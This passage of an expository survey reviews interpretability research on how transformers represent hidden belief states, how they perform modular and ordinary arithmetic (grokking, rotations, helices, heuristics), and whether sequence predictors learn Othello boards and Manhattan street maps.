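Now suppose the lamp is on the correct side only 80 per cent of the time, but the robot can have the lamp reset and look again, and each result is independent. After one look, the robot gives the lamp's side a probability of 0.8. If a second look agrees, the probability rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, and if it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.5. The looks agree 68 per cent of the time, so the robot's chance of success is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is no better than after one look. Two extra looks raise the chance to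 about 0.9, because the robot can follow the majority of the three looks. To work this out in advance, the robot has to apply the update to observations it hasn't made yet.

### Designing an agent with a short memory

Restricting memory keeps tables small, but the right entries can still be hard to find. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best table for an agent that sees only its present observation is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient general method.

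Laurence and colleagues studied tasks in which the environment may respond to earlier events. The design problem for these tasks stays NP-complete even with unlimited memory, provided that each action has a single result. When actions can have several results, the problem's difficulty depends on the agent's memory. For an agent with perfect recall, it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. For an agent that responds only to the present state, it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP but easier than PSPACE.

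Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. The agent chooses a value for x₁, the environment chooses one for y₁, the agent chooses x₂, and so on. The agent wins if the finished formula is true. An agent with perfect recall can base its choice of x₂ on y₁. An agent that responds only to the present state has to fix all its x values in advance, and they must work for every possible set of y values. It is easier to decide whether such fixed values exist than whether an agent with perfect recall can always win, but the answer is more often no.

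The problem is just as hard for an agent that remembers the last k states and actions, for any fixed k. To show this, Laurence and colleagues replace each state with k successive states in which the agent can only wait. By the time it has to choose, it no longer remembers anything earlier, just as the robot no longer remembers the lamp after a long corridor. They also consider agents that ignore the state and follow a fixed list of actions. If the number of actions is limited, deciding whether a suitable list exists is no easier.

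### Belief states inside transformers

A network that predicts a sequence well might store something like a table of recent symbols, or it might compute belief states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) were the first to look for belief states in trained transformers, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They used sources with known hidden states so they could calculate the correct belief after every sequence.

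Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 or switches to either of the others with probability 0.05. The source then emits the symbol that matches the new state with probability 0.85, or either of the others with probability 0.075. With no earlier information, an observer who sees an A assigns 85 per cent probability to the first state. If a B follows, the probabilities of the three states become about 36, 59 and 5 per cent.

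Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. The correct beliefs for all possible Mess3 sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The transformer learned only to predict the next symbol, without being given this pattern or told about the hidden states. It had four layers, represented each position with 64 numbers and read at most ten symbols.

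The researchers then fitted a linear probe to predict the three correct probabilities from the 64 numbers in the final layer. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal. The pattern sharpened gradually during training, and a probe fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences before fitting, the probe's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the fitting.

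Mess3 is a limited test because the correct chances for the next symbol determine the belief, so any network that predicts well must carry this information in some form. In the team's other source, Random-Random-XOR, different beliefs can give the same chances for the next symbol. The source repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer must remember the first bit to predict the third.

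For this source, no single layer of the transformer contained a good linear representation of the 36 possible belief states, but all the layers together did. The team compared distances between pairs of beliefs with distances between the corresponding points in the network. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's distances, while distances between next-symbol probabilities accounted for only 31 per cent. The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later symbols. The representation did not have to be linear, since somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves this task without a linear one.

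Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use this information or how they compute it.

### How the networks compute their beliefs

The update formula works one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all the positions in parallel, using attention to take a weighted sum of information from earlier positions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 starts from the belief an observer would have with no information and adds a separate correction for each symbol, rather than reproducing the step-by-step update. The corrections shrink with distance, by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the chance of switching to a particular other state.

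Adding separate corrections is only approximately right. In a version where x is 0.15 and the source emits the matching symbol 60 per cent of the time, two As in a row should give a belief of 0.735 in the first state, but separate corrections give 0.747. After a long run of As, the belief should be 0.82, but separate corrections give 0.93. In the trained networks, a later stage that works on each position separately adjusts the result to nearly the correct pattern.

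The theory also correctly predicted that the corrections would alternate in sign when x is above 1/3, because the factor 1 − 3x is then negative. Attention weights can't be negative, and a network with one attention unit performed worse on these sources. A network with two units learned the predicted solution, with the units pushing in opposite directions.

A belief about many hidden things at once can need a lot of storage, as a history table can. Five independent parts with three hidden states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a full belief needs 242 numbers. If the parts remain independent given the observations, two numbers for each part are enough, or ten in all. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on such a source, which merged the outputs of all five parts into a single symbol. About 11 dimensions captured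 95 per cent of the variation in the networks' activity, whereas the full belief would have needed 135.

The team then replaced some symbols with random ones, which made beliefs about the parts depend on each other. The networks still learned the compact form within a few hundred training steps, even though it discarded useful information. With heavy noise, their representations later expanded to recover some of it. The preference for separate parts helps when the world has them, but it can delay learning how they interact.

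### Windows that resemble beliefs

Longer training doesn't necessarily bring a network closer to the correct beliefs. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) reports training 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original experiment. Their prediction errors and probe errors fell together. In one run that was ten times longer than these, the probe error stopped falling, rose and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests the network may have been settling on a slightly different representation, because a finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs.

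Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious doubt in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They trained a very small transformer on a source with three hidden states and found that it relied mostly on a few recent symbols. Its output weights almost exactly matched a formula that adds a fixed contribution for each of the last eight symbols. This formula is much smaller than a table with a row for every window, but it also ignores anything further back.

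They also gave language models sequences from 75 different sources, without any extra training. As the sequences got longer, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe could recover the correct belief from nearly every layer. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced its internal activity at one position with activity from a different sequence. In the later layers, this changed the prediction as expected. But for a noisy source whose state changed slowly, it didn't do so in the earliest layers, even though the probe worked well there. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe recovered the belief at every layer, but the replacement didn't change the prediction as expected at any of them.

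Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the best predictions from a limited window, even when a longer memory would help. This is compatible with the earlier probe results. Old symbols gradually lose their relevance in Mess3, so a window can give nearly the correct belief, and the first experiment's sequences were only ten symbols long. The even process would be a better test, because a 0 remains relevant however long the run of 1s after it is.

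Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that form triangles or similar shapes. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, a position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. This was true of none of the three randomly assembled groups used for comparison. Only one of the five also gave good results when Levinson used it to steer the model's output. That group seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person, but the second-person corner was hard to identify even in unaltered text. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

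### From summary to simulator

The two-state machine for the even process can track the source, and with a coin it can also generate new sequences. In the corridor, a one-bit memory is less versatile. A robot that turns according to the bit can find the prize when the lamp is reliable, but the bit doesn't record how far away the lamp is, so it won't help the robot go back and switch the lamp off. A summary that is sufficient for one task can therefore be inadequate for another, which matters for later theorems about agents with many goals.

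Even a full belief state describes only what may be true now. To decide whether to look at an unreliable lamp again, the robot also needs the probability of each possible reading and a way to update its belief for each one. The transformers were trained on sources that involved no actions, so the beliefs recovered from those networks concern what a source will do if nobody interferes.

Ordinary training doesn't push a transformer towards a compact summary, because attention lets it look back at the earlier text at every step. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) therefore added a second training goal, in which a small extra network must predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the transformer also predicts tokens perfectly, its internal state must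 be a belief state. This is because the state gives the probabilities for the next token, each possible token leads to a new state, and repeating these steps gives the probabilities of everything that could follow.

The extra network is a simple simulator, since it can run ahead without the transformer. After training to look two steps ahead, it drafted continuations of Wikipedia text, and the transformer accepted an average of about 4.6 extra tokens at a time. On a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the new training goal raised accuracy from 33 to 55 per cent when the network looked one step ahead. At eight steps ahead, training a transformer to predict several future tokens directly worked nearly as well, reaching 57 per cent compared with 59 for the new goal. In a language model with 1.3 billion weights, the average score on eight standard tests rose only from 58.8 to 59.2,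 and next-token prediction became slightly worse.

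## Arithmetic in neural networks: stored sums and learned methods

Arithmetic is easier to study than ordinary text because every question has a known right answer. In addition modulo 113, sums wrap round after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and a lookup table with one byte per answer would take about 13 kB. Researchers can train a network on some of these sums and test it on the rest.

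If a network has only stored its training sums but ignores the order of the numbers, it can answer 20 + 100 after training on 100 + 20. But if the training set contains 30 per cent of the sums, ignoring order lets the network answer only about 30 per cent of the rest. A network that answers nearly all unseen sums correctly must have learned some kind of method.

### Networks that learned late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on partly filled tables for operations such as addition, division and the combining of permutations, then tested them on the blanks. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not indicate that 5 comes after 4.

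In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half improved very little until about step 100,000, then climbed until it was almost perfect after about a million steps. They called this late improvement "grokking".

The delay is longest when the training set is barely large enough. For permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in the training set, removing 1 per cent raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, accuracy rises on seen and unseen examples at the same time. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) therefore trained on only 20 per cent of the addition table modulo 97.

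The networks never generalised on some tables within the time allowed. One was the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. This short formula generates every entry, but the networks only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,830 sums modulo 113, which is 30 per cent of the total. It had more than 200,000 adjustable weights, more than enough to store these sums. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), it also got nearly all the other sums right.

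The network represents numbers as rotations. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, each hour turns the hand by 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. So 5 is a turn of 257.1 degrees and 4 is a turn of 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full circle plus 102.9 degrees. This leaves the hand pointing to 2, which is 5 + 4 modulo 7.

The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

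cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 5 and 4, the cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and the sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. On the seven-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. With 113 hours on the clock, the neighbours would score 0.998, and a slight error could make one of them score highest. The network avoids this by using several dials that turn at different speeds and adding up their scores. On the seven-hour clock, for example, a second dial could turn twice as far for each hour.

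| Distance from the right answer | First dial | Second dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' network used five dials, which turn by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn for each unit. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2, though some other wrong answers score closer to 5.

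The researchers noticed regular waves in the network's weights and activity, then intervened to test whether the network relied on them. Removing any one of the five dials from the network's outputs sharply increased the error, while removing everything except the dials reduced it by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons (the network's units) with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single dial. The error rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same. Unlike a linear probe, these tests show that the network uses this information.

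### A gradual change behind a sudden one

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could track how it developed during training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did using only the five dials, and how well it did on its training sums without them. A network that has memorised those sums should do almost as well on them when the dials are removed.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training sums without using the dials. From then until about epoch 9,400, its answers to those sums depended increasingly on the dials, although its performance on both seen and unseen sums hardly changed. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part disappeared and the error on unseen sums suddenly dropped. For thousands of epochs, the network had both stored answers and a working method. The stored part probably overrode the method on unseen sums until training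 removed it.

The network's weights shrank during the second phase and faster during the third. This points to weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight towards zero throughout training, so only weights that reduce the error enough stay large.

### Why the method costs less

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this observation into a theory. With weight decay, training minimises

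error + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already answers every training sum correctly can still reduce its error by giving the right answers higher scores, but this takes larger weights. Training therefore favours the mechanism that produces the highest scores from the smallest weights.

Memorising requires larger weights with each extra example, while a general method already handles the new example and needs no increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising needs one unit of weight per hundred examples and the method needs ten units however many there are. Memorising then needs less weight than the method below 1,000 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size. Above it, the network still memorises first because the method takes longer to learn.

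They showed that these conditions are enough to produce grokking by simulating two lookup tables with adjustable strengths. One table had the right answer to every question, and the other was right only on the training questions. When the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, the simulation reproduced the usual late improvement. When that table was less efficient, the improvement never came, and when both strengthened at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation contains no arithmetic, so a grokking curve alone is not evidence that a network computes its answers, and such evidence has to come from examining the inside of the network.

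Varma and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions about real networks, using addition modulo 113. To study pure memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores. Networks that relied almost entirely on rotations needed weights of about the same size regardless of the number of examples.

Another prediction was that a network could lose its method. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then on only a small part of the table. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted sums fell from 100 per cent to almost zero, although the networks still answered all their remaining training sums correctly. The method still worked for the smaller set, but memorising that set required smaller weights. As predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of the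 weight decay.

Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be evenly matched. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly ended with partial accuracy on unseen sums, one reaching 83 per cent. The critical size varies between networks. One network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent accuracy with around 2,000 sums, while networks that had already learned the method kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues accept that their concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which version of the method a network finds.

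Weight decay cannot fully explain grokking, because Power and colleagues' best-known run didn't use it. But Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar restraint. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradual training itself has a weaker built-in preference for the solutions that weight decay favours.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the size of the weights, which affects training error and test error differently. They produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues consider this compatible with their theory, since very large starting weights would be one reason a general method develops slowly. The cause is still disputed. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduced grokking with addition modulo 97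 and proposes the cause named in its title.

In their theory, Varma and colleagues assume that a network has only two options, an inefficient lookup table and an efficient method that always works. They don't expect this assumption to hold for language models, which learn arithmetic alongside spelling, grammar and much else.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something between stored sums and a learned method. They studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number and the answer is a single token. A few attention units copy the two numbers to the position after the equals sign. Neurons in the middle and later layers then raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get most answers right.

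Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, if a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165, only the correct answer, 158, gets support from all three. The researchers call this combination a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one type of rule.

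To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule and compared sums to which the rule applied with sums to which it didn't. Accuracy, initially 95 per cent, fell by an average of 29 per cent, with larger losses on the sums where the rule applied. The loss was partial because the remaining rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum did much more damage.

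The models' mistakes are also consistent with this explanation. On average, more rules applied to the sums Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but together these rules supported the correct answer slightly less. Some rules failed to activate when they should have, and others raised the correct answer's score too little.

Each rule is a condition-action rule that covers many sums, and together the rules form neither a full table nor a general method. ELIZA's rules similarly covered many sentences, but the model, unlike ELIZA, adds up the effects of all the rules that apply. The team followed the training of only one model, Pythia-6.9B, and saw no sign of grokking. The rules accumulated gradually and were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage the team examined.

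### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified method. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. In all three, the internal activity for numbers resembles a helix, a spiral that rises as it turns. The helix combines a straight line, which tracks a number's size, with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

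With these circles, 36 + 59 works like the sums on the small clock. On the circle of ten, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths, which add up to one and a half turns and give a final digit of 5. On the circle of a hundred, 36 and 59 hundredths add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. One unit is 36 degrees on the circle of ten but only 3.6 degrees on the circle of a hundred, so the circle of ten can correct a slight misreading of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this is why models don't just add lengths along the straight line, where noise would cause many more mistakes.

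To check whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal activity for that number. Inserting the complete activity for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, and inserting only the nine numbers that describe the helix raised it by 7.21. A standard nine-number summary of the same activity raised it by 6.13, and a curve without circles raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than the standard summary when the task was to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 or solve a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

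They then followed the calculation through GPT-J. Attention units, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how the model builds the sum's helix, but they suspect it uses trigonometric identities, as in Nanda and colleagues' account.

Even one-layer transformers can combine circles in more than one way. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the "Pizza" algorithm, a rival to the rotation method. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), McCracken and colleagues claim that networks trained on modular addition still share one abstract method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers.

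### Tracing 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the same sum through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute for parts of the model, made of 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable pattern. They then followed how these features influenced the answer and checked the main steps by altering the original model.

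Two processes run side by side. The first estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The second finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The second process works like a lookup table for single digits. It needs at most 100 entries, whereas a table of all sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 needs 10,000. Like the program that Harwood described in reply to his critics, the model picks out the last digits and looks up the result.

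The model also uses the same table entry in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of citations, it predicted 1995 as the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

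The model's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 did not match the trace. The explanation described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to add and to explain addition by separate processes.

They get a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even these accounts describe a simplified substitute for the model and capture a small part of what happens in the model itself.

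### Where the accounts conflict

The heuristics and helix accounts overlap. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that attention units copy the numbers to the final position, where later neurons produce the answer. The same neuron can also fit both accounts. If a neuron responds whenever the sum ends in 5, Nikankin and colleagues can classify it as a rule about final digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark can describe it as reading the circle of ten.

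The researchers disagree about how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues say that circles are only part of the mechanism and that the rules contribute separately, in no particular order. Kantamneni and Tegmark say the model first builds a representation of the sum and then uses it to produce the answer. In GPT-J, the helix for the sum accounted for the activity at some layers better than a standard summary with three times as many numbers, which is good evidence for an organised intermediate step. But replacing the important neurons with formulas based on the helix preserved only about 75 per cent of their performance, and the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, so other rules may also contribute.

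The trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how the accounts might be reconciled. A table for final digits could perform the same function as the circle of ten without trigonometry, and so might supply the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. This is speculative, because the studies used different models and methods, but it agrees with Varma and colleagues' theory, under which a general method may never become more efficient than memorisation when there are very few possible inputs. Adding final digits is addition modulo 10, which has only 100 cases, against 12,769 for addition modulo 113.

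*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives more reason not to infer a method from circles alone. It finds periodic patterns for numbers in every kind of language model it examined, but reports that models with similar patterns can differ fundamentally in how usable the information is. In models trained on addition from scratch, the patterns depended on how the model split numbers into tokens. When each number was a single token, they also depended on the training algorithm.

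*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for problems involving cyclic concepts, for which a small transformer would learn a dedicated clock algorithm.

Most of this evidence concerns numbers short enough to be a single token. With longer numbers, a model must combine digits and carry, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read one digit at a time may work differently. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate mechanisms for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token. It also reports that Štefánik and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at arithmetic depends on how closely its representation of the answer follows the expected waves.

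## Othello games and taxi routes: do sequence predictors recover the world behind the data?

The legal moves in a board game depend on where the pieces are now. A list of past moves doesn't state those positions, whereas an arithmetic question contains everything a network needs to answer it. Several research teams have trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a move in a game or a turn in a taxi ride, without ever showing them the board or the map. They then tested whether the networks had recovered the board or the map.

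### The board behind the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its present colour depends on much of the game so far.

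Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. An arbitrary symbol stood for each of the 60 playable squares, so the input did not indicate which squares are neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 games between expert players.

Before training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93 per cent of the time. Training reduced this to 0.01 per cent for the random games and 5.17 per cent for the expert games. To check whether the network had memorised games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it. This network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on test games missing from its training. Some of those games reach the same boards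 as other games, but the network could benefit from this only by treating different move sequences as leading to the same board.

The researchers then fitted probes to recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. Linear probes were wrong for more than 20 per cent of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Two-layer probes, which can combine information in more complicated ways, were wrong for only 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

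To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its internal activity until the probe gave a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as mistakes any illegal moves it included and any legal moves it left out. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per board, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, for which a table of game histories would have no entry.

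### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to label each disc black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained probes to label each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were right for up to 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 75 per cent for probes trained on black and white.

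Labelling each disc black or white gives the same information as labelling it "mine" or "yours", if one also knows whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. No linear function can compute this combination from the two separate facts, so a linear probe may fail only because the researcher has described the world differently from the way the network encodes it.

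The simpler code also made the board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner or erase the disc by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activity at each layer. Changing the owner led to an average of 0.10 mistakes per board, and erasing the disc led to an average of 0.02.

The network's internal board doesn't explain all of its predictions. From about move 30, the network sometimes worked out the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board, and this became more common as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network probably uses both the board and the simpler cues.

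A network can also encode the board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that even a one-layer transformer encoded the board linearly, but only deeper networks used this encoding to make predictions.

### A board built from local rules

A person following a game from a list of moves would probably update the board after each move. Othello-GPT cannot work this way, because each update depends on the previous one, and the model's eight layers are too few for 60 updates in a row.

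*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that Lin and colleagues discovered in 2024. One neuron responds when the latest move is A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who has just moved. These squares form a line inwards from the edge of the board, and a disc at the end of such a line often traps the others. But if the move trapped discs only along a diagonal, nothing on this line changes colour, and other rules have to outweigh the neuron's mistake.

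Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree with up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In one of the later layers, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced those neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

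They also switched off the neurons for one particular line of discs that can make a square legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that line made it legal, compared with 0.76 per cent where a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions something else also supports the move. Some of that support may not come from local rules. Singh and colleagues mention that Maar (2025) found circuits that carry changes of ownership across the board from one move to the next.

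These rules resemble the bag of heuristics that other researchers found language models use for arithmetic. They are much less compact than the official rules of Othello, which use one description of trapping for all squares and directions. But each local rule applies to a huge number of boards, and together the rules reconstruct boards that never occurred in training. They are therefore reusable parts of a generative model, though an untidy one that will make errors where the rules fail to correct one another.

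### Repeating the Othello experiments

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the same two collections of Othello games. After training on all 20 million random games, every model's preferred move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained from scratch.

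The researchers also fitted mappings between the internal activity of different models and found that the models represented board positions in very similar ways. They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models learned the board. The similarity makes it unlikely that the representation is an accident of one network's training, but the models could also have similar representations because they learned similar shortcuts.

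A network's top-ranked move can be legal even when the network gives some probability to illegal ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total rose during the game and reached 7.1 per cent by move 58. They also gave the network games that contained illegal moves. Linear probes could distinguish these from legal moves and identify whether the player had used an occupied square, failed to trap any discs or moved out of turn. The size of the change in the network's activity from one move to the next, which can be measured without a probe, was a weaker signal of an illegal move. It correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of one illegal and one legal move about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

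### Telling histories apart

Legal moves can be poor evidence of a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

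They therefore proposed two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which groups histories by their possible futures. Both tests look several steps ahead. Suppose two taxis with the same destination have reached the same corner by different routes. Any sequence of turns possible for one is possible for the other. If a network accepts "east, east, south" after one route but rejects it after the other, it fails the compression test.

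In both tests, a network accepts a sequence if it gives every turn a probability above 1 per cent. The distinction test uses taxis at different corners. If "east, east, south" is possible from only one corner, the network should accept it only there. Precision is the share of the network's predicted differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it predicts.

### Manhattan without a map

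Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some real intersections appear more than once on the map because the turns allowed there can depend on the direction of arrival. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

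For new pairs of start and end points, 96 to 99 per cent of the networks' routes were possible. The first network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. All three seemed to have learned the map by the usual standards, but not by the new tests.

| Training routes | Preferred next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
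|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The low scores in the first two rows may exaggerate the problem. Those networks were trained on efficient drivers' routes, so they should give a low probability to a legal turn that wastes time. The tests would then score them as if they had predicted that the turn was illegal. This objection applies less to the third network, which was trained on random turns of every kind. But the compression test is strict, because a single rejected sequence out of 30 samples counts as a failure. The third network scored 100 per cent when tested only one turn ahead.

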